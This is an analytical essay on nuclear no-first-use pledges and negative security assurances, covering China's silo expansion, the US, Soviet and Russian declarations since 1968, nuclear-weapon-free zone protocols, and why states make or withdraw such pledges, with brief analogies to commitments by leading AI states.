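Silos cannot move, and anyone with a satellite can find them, so they help a retaliatory force only if there are too many to destroy or if their missiles can be launched before the attack lands. China's new silo fields could meet both conditions. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of the 350 new silos would need 700, and would have to target empty silos too unless it knew which ones were empty. The desert fields also lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which matters to a government that fears losing its deterrent in a non-nuclear war.

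The same silos would help a state that intended to strike first. If China puts one single-warhead missile in each of the desert silos, its intercontinental force could grow from just over 400 warheads to about 600, many of them ready to launch at short notice. Satellite images would not show whether the crews expected orders to strike first or only to retaliate.

Launch on warning is defensive in one respect, because the enemy has to fire first. A force that can do it is also harder to disarm, so a rival has less reason to try. Kristensen and colleagues note that the United States and Russia have long had such a posture and insist that it is stabilising. The same researchers argue that China's preparations may only be meant to let it disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, not necessarily on warning.

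But launch on warning is hard to reconcile with the wording of China's promise. In the 2025 white paper China describes its defence policy as "striking only after being attacked", and in its April 2026 report to the NPT review conference it promised a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". A missile launched on warning takes off before any enemy warhead has exploded. Chinese officials could reasonably reply that an incoming missile is already an attack. That reply fails if the warning is false or the incoming missile is conventional, because China would then have used nuclear weapons first, in the mistaken belief that it was responding to a nuclear attack.

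Chinese leaders would have only "a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact" to check a warning, according to Hans Kristensen, whom Cheng quotes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automating nuclear retaliation. It also cites praise for a missile-force research official who had removed security measures that slowed down command. Launch on warning makes it more likely that even a sincere government would break a no-first-use pledge by accident.

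Bayes' rule can quantify this ambiguity. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is preparing to use nuclear weapons first, and a 90% chance that it would have built the silos if it were. If a China that planned only to retaliate would have built them 60% of the time, seeing them should raise the analyst's estimate from 30% to 39%. If it would have built them 20% of the time, the estimate should rise to 66%. Much of the dispute about China's intentions is about how likely it would have been to build the silos for retaliation alone.

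### The case for doubt

Sceptics answer that China did not need 350 new silos to be able to retaliate. It lived for decades with a small force, including during some of the tensest years of the Cold War. Even Kristensen and colleagues, who mostly lean towards continuity, think that no enemy could prevent all retaliation, because China's mobile launchers are dispersed in tunnels across vast mountain ranges. The sceptics argue that if a few surviving missiles are enough to deter, as Mao believed, the new silos must have some further purpose.

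The pledge has also been convenient for China. *China and No First Use*, a Pacific Forum paper by Alberque, a former head of NATO's arms control centre, argues that China uses the pledge to distract from its build-up, deny any need for arms control and delay a response. According to the paper, China made the pledge in 1964 to deflect criticism for abandoning its earlier claim that it would not seek nuclear weapons. China proposed a no-first-use treaty in 1994, while refusing to join the other nuclear states' pause in testing, and again in 2024, during its build-up. The timing suggests that China values the pledge as public relations. It is weaker evidence about whether China would break the pledge, because a government may also keep a promise to protect its image.

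China's secrecy is a stronger reason for scepticism. China has barely acknowledged the silo fields, and since 2017 it has not reported its stocks of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It has never defined the "minimum" force it promises to keep or the "arms race" it promises to avoid, so it could build any number of warheads without breaking either promise. The Pentagon also finds that Beijing shows "no appetite" for arms control talks. If China's motives are purely defensive, it could reassure others fairly easily by disclosing more, although this would also help an enemy find its missiles.

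The pledge may also be less absolute than it sounds. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that he could drive a truck through China's no-first-use policy. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. The Pentagon believes Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat in a conventional war over Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule.

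A larger force might help China even if it kept its pledge. The United States might stay out of a war over Taiwan for fear that it would turn nuclear, without China firing or openly threatening to fire a nuclear weapon. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review warned that China's new forces could give it options of this kind.

### The case for continuity

Defenders of the pledge think China had good reason to expand its arsenal even if it meant to use it only in retaliation. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), Fravel and Medeiros argued that China wanted to be certain it could retaliate with unacceptable damage. At that time China was deploying its first road-mobile intercontinental missiles, and some analysts already saw a move towards nuclear war-fighting and a much larger arsenal. The arsenal eventually grew, but China kept the pledge. Fiona Cunningham, another specialist on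 Chinese strategy, argues much the same about the current build-up, that China still wants to prevent nuclear coercion and be sure it can retaliate, and has changed only the means.

China may have changed its nuclear forces because its main adversary changed. Zhang argues that a force designed to hit Soviet cities was nearly useless against the United States, which China came to see as its main adversary after 2011. The United States has accurate missiles that could destroy Chinese launchers, and defences that might stop the missiles that survive. These two threats affect the two shares in the formula above. Chinese experts have worried about both for decades, as Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment (2021) described before the full scale of the build-up was clear. Zhang says China settled the size of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016, and is using warhead designs completed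 before it stopped testing in 1996.

If Zhang is right, China should expand its arsenal when the United States expands its missile defences and level off when it does not. The United States is now planning Golden Dome, a missile shield that would include interceptors in space, so further Chinese expansion would fit Zhang's account as well as the sceptics'. It would be more informative if China stopped at around 1,000 warheads while American defences stayed limited.

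Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan argued in 2023 that China and the United States are in a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look aggressive to the other. China's mixing of nuclear and conventional missiles makes the dilemma worse. Hiim finds that Washington regards its missile defences as a response to the world in general, while Beijing sees them as aimed at China. On this view, China's build-up could alarm the United States as much as it does even if China had no plans to use nuclear weapons first.

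Defenders can also point to practices and policies that have not changed. Tong Zhao has written that Chinese launch exercises assume an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, and that crews practise in simulated radioactive contamination. Cheng checked five indicators that China might be leaving no first use and found changes in two, the number of warheads on missiles and the level of alert. China still did not appear to rehearse first use, recent government statements still included the pledge, and those in China who wanted to abandon it remained a minority. Cheng concludes that China still follows the pledge but might abandon it if its leaders thought the regime's survival was at stake.

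First use against the United States would also be close to suicidal. Even 1,500 warheads, the Pentagon's highest projection for 2035, would be less than half the current American stockpile. But China would have this reason for restraint even if it had promised nothing.

Zhao has become less certain. Writing again for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he asked whether China was still committed to its traditionally limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States. He also worries that China's nuclear experts are losing touch with an increasingly closed leadership. If so, reassurances from people like General Yao are weaker evidence of the leadership's intentions than they were in 2013.

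The case for continuity is stronger for the present than for the future. The best evidence for it is that China keeps most of its warheads in storage, since a government planning a surprise strike would want far more than 34 on missiles. In a long crisis, though, China would have time to mount the rest and could still use nuclear weapons first. Xi may also keep warheads in storage because he does not trust his missile force with armed weapons in peacetime. American intelligence agencies concluded in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly, and China has since dismissed a series of senior officers.

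### How quickly posture can change

China's small nuclear force once made its no-first-use pledge easy to believe, mainly because China had so little to gain by breaking it. Few of its missiles could reach the continental United States and most of its warheads were in storage, so a first strike on America made no sense. Rivals could therefore relax without deciding whether Chinese leaders were sincere. For the same reason, the decades in which China kept its pledge reveal less about its leaders' restraint than they seem to.

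The expansion removed part of that support. China doubled its arsenal in about seven years, and outsiders learned of the silo fields only in 2021, more than a year after construction began. Trust could not grow that quickly, and outsiders had no agreed way to check what the silos were for. A country's forces can make its pledge more or less plausible, but they cannot prove that it will be kept, because a government that is sincere today may build forces that a later government uses differently.

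Some features of a nuclear force change much more slowly than others. Mounting stored warheads on missiles takes hours or days, and commercial satellites may miss it. Digging hundreds of silos takes years, and producing plutonium takes even longer. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China's existing stocks of nuclear material could support about 1,000 warheads, and that China would have to produce more material to add another 1,000 by 2035. Analysts therefore watch two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu, on the south-east coast, which China insists are civilian but which could produce large amounts of plutonium.

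Storing warheads and missiles separately may thus give a rival a few days' warning of a change, while a shortage of plutonium could give years. A state that wants others to believe its promise of restraint, over nuclear weapons or AI, would do best to give up something it could not quickly or secretly get back.

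## What did the United States and the Soviet Union promise states without nuclear weapons?

Unlike China, whose assurance had no exceptions, the United States and the Soviet Union attached several to theirs, and each chose its wording with the other's alliance in mind. As they revised the wording over the following decades, the countries left unprotected kept changing.

### The bargain of 1968

During the NPT negotiations in the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons wanted a negative security assurance in the treaty itself. In February 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a clause banning nuclear use against any non-nuclear member that had no nuclear weapons on its soil. West Germany, Italy and Turkey hosted American warheads, so the clause would have left them out and given them a reason to send the warheads home. The United States relied on those warheads to defend its allies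 and did not accept the clause.

The nuclear states kept security assurances out of the NPT by offering to deal with them separately. *United States Policy on Negative Security Assurances*, an American policy paper from shortly before the treaty's 1990 review conference, describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union indicated that they would give assurances if the negotiations succeeded. In return, the countries that had insisted on a clause about assurances dropped their demand.

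In June 1968, twelve days before the NPT opened for signature, the Security Council adopted Resolution 255, with India, Pakistan and Brazil among those abstaining. The resolution contained only a positive assurance, so a country that joined the NPT accepted a legal ban on building nuclear weapons in exchange for an offer of help. It would wait another ten years for a general promise that Washington or Moscow would not use such weapons against it.

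### The 1978 declarations

The Soviet Union gave its assurance in May 1978, at a UN special session on disarmament. The United States followed in June and put its text on record at the UN that November. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Security Assurances* (2010) reprints both.

| | Soviet Union, 1978 | United States, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | States that renounce making and acquiring nuclear weapons | NPT members, and states with a comparable binding commitment |
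| Condition about territory | No nuclear weapons on the state's soil | None |
| Exception for attacks | None | Attacks on the United States, its forces or its allies by a state allied to a nuclear state, or associated with one in the attack |
| Threats of nuclear use | Not covered | Not covered |

The Soviet promise, like Kosygin's clause, depended on where nuclear weapons were, while the American promise depended on what a country did. West Germany could not qualify for the Soviet assurance however it behaved, because nuclear weapons were stationed there. Poland, a Soviet ally, would have lost the American assurance only if it joined an attack. Norway, a NATO member, allowed no nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime, so on paper it would have kept the Soviet assurance even if it had joined a NATO attack on the Soviet Union.

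The United States made its exception because NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war. Many of the invading divisions would have come from Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which were all non-nuclear members of the NPT. Without the exception, the United States would have been promising not to use nuclear weapons against those countries.

The exception could also reach well beyond Europe, because it covered a state "associated with" a nuclear power in "carrying out or sustaining" an attack. *United States Policy on Negative Security Assurances* gives the example of Egypt, which attacked Israel in 1973 with weapons supplied by the Soviet Union. If the 1978 promise had existed then, a literal reading would have left Egypt unprotected, although Egypt would not have qualified anyway because it did not join the NPT until 1981. The paper dismisses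 the idea that Washington would have used nuclear weapons on a country for buying Soviet arms. That is probably right, but Egypt's safety would then have depended on American good sense rather than on the promise.

Egypt complained before the 1990 conference that the nuclear powers had tailored their declarations to their own allies. The paper argues that a truly non-aligned country had nothing to fear, since the exception applied only to attackers with a nuclear partner. This argument would have reassured Sweden more than the many countries that bought weapons from Moscow, which might have been considered Soviet partners.

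### 1995: four matching promises

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and a conference was to open on 17 April 1995 to decide how long to extend it. The nuclear states wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. On 5 and 6 April the United States, Russia, Britain and France issued negative assurances that the French representative called "practically identical".

Four years after the Warsaw Pact dissolved, Russia gave up the condition about weapons on a country's territory and adopted the Western exception for attacks made with a nuclear ally. This gave Germany, which still hosted American warheads, a Russian assurance that West Germany had never had. The United States stopped covering countries outside the NPT that had made comparable commitments. It also widened the exception to protect formal allies and any other state "towards which it has a security commitment".

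The American declaration also added the condition that a country had to be keeping its NPT obligations to be eligible for any benefits of membership. The idea had been around for some time, and the policy paper had recommended making it clear at the 1990 conference.

On 11 April the Security Council adopted Resolution 984, which covered both kinds of assurance. The Council only took note "with appreciation" of the five nuclear states' negative assurances, which added nothing to their legal force. It was more specific about positive assurances than it had been in 1968, listing an investigation, medical and humanitarian aid, and compensation from the attacker among the possible responses to a nuclear attack. In May the conference extended the NPT indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states had made their commitment permanent in exchange for statements that a later government could revise.

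### 2010 and 2022: the alliance exception disappears

The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review removed the alliance exception from the American assurance and added a promise not to threaten nuclear use. The assurance still covered only NPT members that complied with their non-proliferation obligations. The United States also reserved the right to adjust it if biological weapons became a greater danger. The Biden administration repeated the main promise in 2022.

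The Arms Control Association lists the old alliance exception as still applying to the 2010 assurance, although its wording contains no such exception. A future administration could read the assurance the same way, arguing that no administration had formally withdrawn the 1995 text.

It is also unclear how much of the 2022 review still applies. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the current administration has suggested that it will not conduct a posture review, so the book reprints parts of the 2018 review. American diplomats repeated the basic assurance in May 2025, but other governments do not know whether the 2018 caveat about new technologies applies again now that the president who introduced it is back in office.

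### A worked example

Suppose five countries without nuclear weapons want to know whether each promise would protect them. All belong to the NPT and comply with it unless the table indicates otherwise.

| Country | Soviet Union 1978 | United States 1978 | Russia 1995 | United States 1995 | United States 2010 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts a rival's nuclear weapons but attacks nobody | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
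| Hosts none, but joins a nuclear ally's attack | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks alone, using chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has renounced nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT | Yes | Only if the renunciation is legally binding | No | No | No |
| Belongs to the NPT but is secretly building a bomb | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

As the third row shows, a country that used chemical weapons on American troops would still have been covered by every version of the assurance, provided it had no nuclear partner. Iraq was in roughly this position in 1991, and American officials' public statements then were much less clear than the 1978 text.

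The 2010 version leaves out the fewest countries. The NPT has 191 members by the United Nations count, and South Sudan is the only UN member without nuclear weapons that does not belong to it. In practice, the 2010 version otherwise excludes countries that break the rules, most importantly Iran.

The case for a compliance condition is that a country that cheats on the NPT should not enjoy the benefits of membership, and that the threat of losing them gives it a reason to comply. But the condition withdraws the promise from the country most likely to fear an attack, which gives it another reason to want a bomb. It also lets the nuclear state judge whether a country has complied. Britain excludes only countries in "material breach", while the American wording has no such threshold. An AI leader that promised not to coerce any country that behaved responsibly would be giving itself the same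 power to decide who deserved protection.

In 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards obligations. American and Israeli forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites that year and again in 2026. They used conventional weapons, so the attacks would not have broken a negative security assurance even if one had fully covered Iran.

### Are the declarations legally binding?

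A government can bind itself in law by making a public statement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the World Court over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. French leaders then announced that the tests would end, and in its 1974 *Nuclear Tests* judgments the Court held that these announcements bound France. The Court said that a unilateral declaration creates a legal obligation if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound.

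Some lawyers think the Court went too far. They would limit the rule to promises that a state makes during negotiations, or that other states have relied on in good faith. *United States Policy on Negative Security Assurances* argues that the American assurance might meet even these stricter tests, because the assurance grew out of the NPT negotiations and non-nuclear states had arguably relied on it when they stayed in the treaty.

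The case that these assurances are legally binding is weakest on intention, because the United States had never declared that it considered itself bound. A state that wants to be bound can easily say so. When Egypt reopened the Suez Canal in 1957, it published the terms on which it would run the canal, stated that they bound it in international law and registered them with the UN. The United States, by contrast, reserved the right to adjust its 2010 assurance, which suggests that it wanted to keep its options open. The Arms Control Association calls the five states' pledges nonbinding, and those states have mostly treated them that way.

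The policy paper proposed that Washington declare its assurance binding, offer to exchange diplomatic notes with any NPT member in good standing, or sign an agreement with Britain. It recommended taking at least one such step because doing so would show respect for non-nuclear states "at no significant cost to American security". The logic of cheap talk suggests that such an easy step might not have reassured many of them, because a state could take it without intending to keep its promise. However, according to the paper, countries like Egypt probably resented the unequal treatment most and had no naive faith in international law. If so, even an easy concession might have helped.

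### Protocols to the nuclear-weapon-free zones

The protocols are binding, but they too have exceptions and let states withdraw. The nuclear states' promise to Latin America and the Caribbean is in Protocol II to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026). It has no exception for alliances and does not allow reservations.

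When the United States ratified the protocol in 1971, it therefore filed an "understanding" instead. This said that if a member of the zone made an armed attack with a nuclear state's help, Washington would regard the attack as incompatible with the treaty and could suspend its own obligations. The 1978 declaration contained the same alliance exception. A nuclear state can also leave the protocol on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are at stake. A binding promise is still harder to abandon than a declaration, because the government has to give notice, which gives other states time to respond.

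Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse (2026), in *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order*, consulted officials from all the nuclear-weapon-free zones about their dealings with the nuclear states. They found that protocols were easier to obtain when the terms restricted military movements less. Central Asia, with clear land borders and few disputes about transit, had less trouble than Southeast Asia, where the nuclear states worry about navigation and military mobility. In the South Pacific, several nuclear states attached reservations that limit their commitments.

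Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, declared itself a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1992. It spent years seeking a binding assurance, but the nuclear states refused to give one to an individual country because they feared setting a precedent. In 2012 it settled for parallel political declarations.

### The failure to agree on a general treaty

A single treaty could give every non-nuclear NPT member the same assurance. Diplomats have discussed such a treaty in Geneva since about 1980, at what is now called the Conference on Disarmament. The conference works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports that the conference has not even agreed on a programme of work in its current session.

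At first the nuclear states could blame the lack of a binding agreement on their differing formulas. The Soviet condition about territory, for example, was incompatible with NATO's nuclear deployments. That explanation became much weaker after 1995, when four of the five had nearly the same text. In 2000 all the NPT's members agreed that legally binding assurances would strengthen the treaty. In 2003 New Zealand submitted a draft on behalf of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, Sweden and South Africa. It included the alliance exception and the compliance condition from the nuclear states' declarations, but it made no progress. The main obstacle seems to have been reluctance to be legally bound, since the sponsors had already accepted most of the wording.

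The 2026 NPT Review Conference did no better. The Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon* reports that in the first week several countries again asked for binding assurances and for the nuclear states to ratify the outstanding zone protocols. An early draft also called on states to adopt no first use. The association's *Into the Final Week* reports that the United States and Russia were among those opposing that paragraph, while China was open to rewording it.

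The Arms Control Association found that the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, though they agreed on little else that month. Even with weaker language on assurances, the conference failed to adopt the document, mainly because of a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and also wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. The next review conference is in 2031.

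### Did the assurances stop anyone from building a bomb?

The best statistical evidence concerns security guarantees to allies, which are a different kind of promise. In 2014 the political scientists Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that countries with such a guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Knopf, who edited a 2012 collection of case studies on security assurances, distinguishes these guarantees from the assurances that nuclear states offer more widely to discourage proliferation.

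An ally promises to fight for a state, while a country that gives a negative assurance promises only not to use nuclear weapons against it. An ally also has more leverage over the state it protects. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon a weapons programme by putting their alliance in question. The United States could hardly have done the same by threatening to withdraw a negative assurance, because that would have sounded like a threat of nuclear attack.

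Latin America offers a rough test of negative assurances alone. All five nuclear states had ratified the Tlatelolco protocol by January 1979, so Argentina and Brazil could have had binding assurances from all of them by bringing the treaty fully into force for themselves. Neither did so until 1994, after they had ended their nuclear rivalry, so the offer of binding assurances was not enough to bring them in. In Southeast Asia, no country has built a bomb even though no nuclear state has signed the protocol to the region's own treaty. This is weaker evidence, because countries there also have the general NPT assurances, and Thailand and the Philippines are American allies.

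Samuel and colleagues heard something similar in their consultations. Officials in several regions said the more immediate benefit of a zone was less mistrust among neighbours, and they ranked protection from the nuclear powers second. These officials have an interest in presenting their zones as successful even where the protocols are incomplete, but their account fits what happened in Argentina and Brazil.

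A negative assurance should matter most to a country that fears the state making it, as a rival of an AI leader would. Few cases fit, and the results are not encouraging. China's no-first-use pledge was nearly ten years old when India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, tested its first nuclear device in 1974. In September 2005 the United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking North Korea with nuclear or conventional weapons, but North Korea tested a bomb 13 months later. North Korea had some reason to doubt American goodwill, because the US Treasury had acted against a bank holding North Korean money days before the assurance.

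## Why has the weaker side usually made the pledge?

A state that would lose a nuclear exchange has an obvious reason to propose that nobody start one, but weakness doesn't explain every state's choice. China had tested only one bomb when it pledged no first use in 1964, and India's arsenal was still small when it followed after its 1998 tests. But the Soviet Union made the pledge in 1982 with nuclear forces about as strong as the American ones, and Pakistan has always refused, though its arsenal is about the size of India's.

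Separating nuclear from conventional strength makes the pattern clearer. A state gains little from the option of using nuclear weapons first if it expects to win a conventional war without them, or if its nuclear force is so much smaller than its enemy's that using it first would be suicidal.

| Case | Nuclear strength | Conventional strength | Need for first use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
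| China, 1964 | Far weaker than the superpowers | Huge but poorly equipped army | Little, since it would invite destruction | Pledged |
| Soviet Union, 1982 | Equal to the United States | Stronger than NATO in Europe | Little | Pledged |
| NATO, 1982 | Equal to the Soviet Union | Weaker in Europe, by its own estimate | High | Refused |
| Russia, 1993 | Equal to the United States | In steep decline | Rising | Withdrew the Soviet pledge |
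| India, after 1998 | Similar to Pakistan, weaker than China | Stronger than Pakistan, weaker than China | Little against Pakistan, uncertain against China | Pledged, with exceptions |
| Pakistan, after 1998 | Similar to India | Weaker than India | High | Refused |
| United States, 2010 to 2022 | Equal to Russia, far stronger than China | Stronger than any rival | Little for itself, more in its allies' eyes | Refused |

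More precisely, the cases suggest that states give up the option they need least and take it back when they come to need it. But there are few cases, and it is easy to decide in hindsight what a government must have needed. North Korea fits this rule badly. It made a conditional pledge in 2016 even though its conventional forces were weaker than its enemies', but by 2022 its law allowed first use. The best test is the Soviet and Russian case, because the nuclear arsenal remained formidable while the conventional balance reversed.

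### The Soviet pledge and its withdrawal

On 15 June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read a message from Leonid Brezhnev to the UN General Assembly (reported at the time in Morris, *USSR pledges no first use of A-arms*). *Message from L.I. Brezhnev* (1982) declares that the Soviet Union "assumes an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear ...", with immediate effect. Brezhnev's stated reason was that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation. He added that if the other nuclear powers made an equally clear promise, this would in practice amount to a ban on all use of nuclear weapons.

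The message also contained a qualification that China's pledge lacked. Brezhnev wrote that the Soviet Union would "continue to take into account how the other nuclear Powers act" and whether they followed its good example. He did not say what would happen if they did not, so a later Soviet government could have cited this sentence as grounds for withdrawing the pledge.

The Soviet Union gave up little by making this promise. It expected its armies to have the advantage in a conventional war in Europe, and NATO countered that advantage by threatening to use nuclear weapons first. The timing also helped Moscow, because NATO planned to put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe and many Europeans opposed them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Drops No-First-Use Pledge on Its Nuclear Weapons* describes the pledge as a long-standing propaganda tool that Moscow used to encourage demands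 for the removal of American nuclear weapons. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *New Hot Air After Old?*, argues that Brezhnev issued his challenge knowing that Washington would reject it. Western governments doubted that the Soviet Union had changed its war plans to match the pledge.

The Soviet pledge was useful propaganda, but a government that expected to win without using nuclear weapons first could also have meant it sincerely. But the promise would hold only as long as the Soviet Union kept its advantage in conventional forces, and that advantage was what NATO feared most.

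By 1993 that advantage had gone. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved, and Russia's military was short of money. On 2 November Russia's Security Council approved a new military doctrine, and President Yeltsin adopted it by decree the same day. The published provisions (Russian Federation, 1993) replace Brezhnev's promise with a negative security assurance to non-nuclear members of the NPT, with an alliance exception much like the American one of 1978. They do not explicitly revoke the promise. The same document states that Russia "regards no state as its enemy", so Russia did not drop the pledge in response to a new enemy.

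Defence Minister Pavel Grachev made the change explicit to reporters. "Is there any other policy in France?" he asked. "Is there any other policy in the United States?" He said that the Soviet Union had made the promise and that Russia was a different state. But Russia had kept the Soviet Union's seat on the Security Council and most of its nuclear weapons. A promise that a successor government can disown so easily offers little protection once the government that made it is gone.

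The new assurance may also have been meant to pressure Ukraine. It did not cover Ukraine, because the country still had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and had not joined the NPT. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Russian observers thought Moscow had chosen the wording to push Ukraine into giving up the weapons and joining the treaty.

Withdrawing the pledge did Russia almost no diplomatic harm in the West. Western governments could hardly condemn Russia for adopting their own position, and few people had believed the pledge. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'New Doctrine'* found no cause for "instant alarm" because the change put Russia in line with Western policy, and the Los Angeles Times called the old promise "hot air to begin with". Breaking the pledge in a war would have been far more serious, but a government can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it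 first.

Russia later became more open about its need for first use. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Said to be Pondering Nuclear Use Options* (1997) reports that in January 1997 a Moscow newspaper published what it said were draft proposals for military reform, which apparently included nuclear first use in response to a conventional attack. The security concept Russia issued that year allowed nuclear use only if the country's existence was threatened. The Arms Control Association's *Putin Signs New Military Doctrine, Fleshing Out Security Concept* reports that Russia widened the conditions in 2000 and for the first time explicitly included attacks with other weapons of mass destruction. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Russia's wording on conventional attack in effect mirrors NATO's position in the Cold War. Conventional superiority had passed from Moscow to NATO, and the two sides'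 views on first use had switched as a result.

### NATO's refusal in 1982

NATO's strategy from 1967 was "flexible response". The alliance would first meet an attack at whatever level the attacker chose, but might escalate to nuclear weapons if it was losing. In April 1982 four former American officials challenged this strategy in *Foreign Affairs*. They were McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson; George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow; Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary; and Gerard Smith, who had led the American team in strategic arms talks. Their article is among the White House papers in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021).

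They argued that nobody had given a persuasive reason to believe a nuclear war would stay limited. The only clear barrier against escalation was between conventional war and any use of nuclear weapons. NATO's threat to cross it was becoming less believable, because carrying it out might destroy the countries NATO meant to save. The threat also frightened European voters and led planners to demand ever more kinds of nuclear weapons.

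The four called for a study before NATO made the pledge, and accepted that NATO would first need confidence in its conventional defences, which they thought it could afford. They considered promising only not to use nuclear weapons early in a war, which would still allow their use as a last resort if defeat was near, but worried that exceptions "easily become rules". They also admitted that neither side could ever be certain the other would keep such a promise in a large war, but thought a joint pledge would make the consequences of a sudden nuclear attack worse for whoever launched it.

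*Address by Secretary of State Haig* gave the Reagan administration's answer the same week. Haig said a no-first-use pledge would be "tantamount to making Europe safe for conventional aggression". He argued that NATO would have nothing to offset Soviet conventional strength unless the United States took steps such as bringing back conscription, tripling the size of its armed forces and putting its economy on a wartime footing, which the pledge's advocates seldom proposed. This fits the strength-and-need rule, because the administration rejected the pledge while thinking it needed the option of using nuclear weapons first.

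Four West Germans replied in the summer issue: the political scientist Karl Kaiser, the former defence minister Georg Leber, the Christian Democrat Alois Mertes and the retired general Franz-Joseph Schulze. *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops* (Mertes and Leber, 1983) restated their case when American Catholic bishops were considering a similar position. It argued that a Soviet conventional attack on Western Europe, even a successful one, would not threaten the existence of either the Soviet Union or the United States, and that only the possibility of nuclear escalation made such an attack too dangerous to try. Mertes and Leber thought stronger conventional defences would increase the attacker's losses but could not replace the fear of nuclear escalation, and they doubted that European democracies would pay for such defences.

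The two sides agreed that nuclear war would be catastrophic but disagreed about which risk to reduce. The chance of nuclear war is the chance of any war times the chance that it turns nuclear. Suppose NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first kept the chance of war at 1% per decade, and half of such wars would turn nuclear, so the chance of nuclear war was 0.5%. If a pledge cut the share that turned nuclear to a fifth, nuclear war would become more likely only if the chance of war rose above 2.5%. An American might therefore accept a rise to 2%, but a West German would not, because even a conventional war would have devastated Germany. Mertes and Leber wanted a ban on the first use of any weapon, and noted that the UN Charter already contained one.

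They also feared that Moscow could intimidate Western Europe without fighting if Europeans lost faith in American protection. A pledge can have this effect if the ally or the rival believes it would change what an army does, even if it would not.

The Germans defended the option of early nuclear use, but one of them, Schulze, also saw "an urgent need to raise the nuclear threshold" by strengthening conventional forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring NATO's Flexible Response*. He and the four Americans agreed on that but disagreed about whether NATO should then tell the Soviet Union that it would never use nuclear weapons first.

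### The United States after the Cold War

By the late 1990s NATO had conventional superiority over any likely opponent, and Germany no longer faced the Soviet tanks it had once needed the nuclear threat to hold back. In late 1998 the German government proposed that the alliance adopt no first use. That government was new, so the change in the military balance may not fully explain the proposal.

The American defence secretary, William Cohen, rejected the proposal, arguing that ambiguity left an enemy with chemical or biological weapons unsure how the United States would respond. Graham and Tomero (2000), in *Obligations For Us All*, replied that NATO could already answer such an attack with devastating conventional force. They asked, in effect, why Egypt or Iran, which faced similar threats much closer to home, should do without nuclear threats against chemical weapons if even the world's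 strongest alliance needed them.

Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, recounts three later American reviews that reached the same result as Cohen. In 2010 the Obama administration considered no first use but worried that it might need the nuclear threat to deter a North Korean invasion of the South, perhaps backed by chemical and biological weapons. In 2016 several cabinet members blocked a late attempt to change the policy. Soon afterwards, Vice President Biden said it was hard to imagine a plausible case in which the United States would need to use nuclear weapons first.

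Biden promised a sole-purpose policy when he ran for president, but his administration's 2022 review adopted neither that nor no first use. The administration had asked allied governments for their views and met broad opposition, including from Asia. Allies feared that a change would weaken deterrence or embolden their enemies. Their objections mattered especially because the administration was anxious to repair alliances after Trump's first term.

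The rule predicts that a state as strong as the United States would make the pledge. Mount reports that most members of the American defence community, including most officials, regard first use as virtually unthinkable. The rule fits the American case only if it counts the needs of allies as well as those of the state itself. That amendment is reasonable, because the United States has promised to defend those allies, but it makes the rule harder to refute. Some Americans also want the option for the United States itself, and Mount cites a former Trump official who argued that a limited nuclear strike on an invasion fleet might be better than losing Taiwan.

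The long American refusal to pledge no first use is also evidence that such declarations are more than words. A pledge would have embarrassed Moscow in 1982 and pleased much of the world in 2010, yet successive administrations declined to make one, and allied governments lobbied against it. They evidently expected a pledge to change what somebody believed. Their opposition suggests that making the pledge would have had drawbacks, though it does not show that a president would have kept it in a war.

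### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 but took opposite positions on first use. India has the larger army and economy, and could expect to do well in a conventional war with Pakistan. It promised not to use nuclear weapons first and confirmed this policy in 2003, with the exception for chemical and biological attacks described earlier. Pakistan relies on the threat of first use to offset India's conventional strength, and Alberque argues that deterrence between the two could break down if Pakistan gave up that threat.

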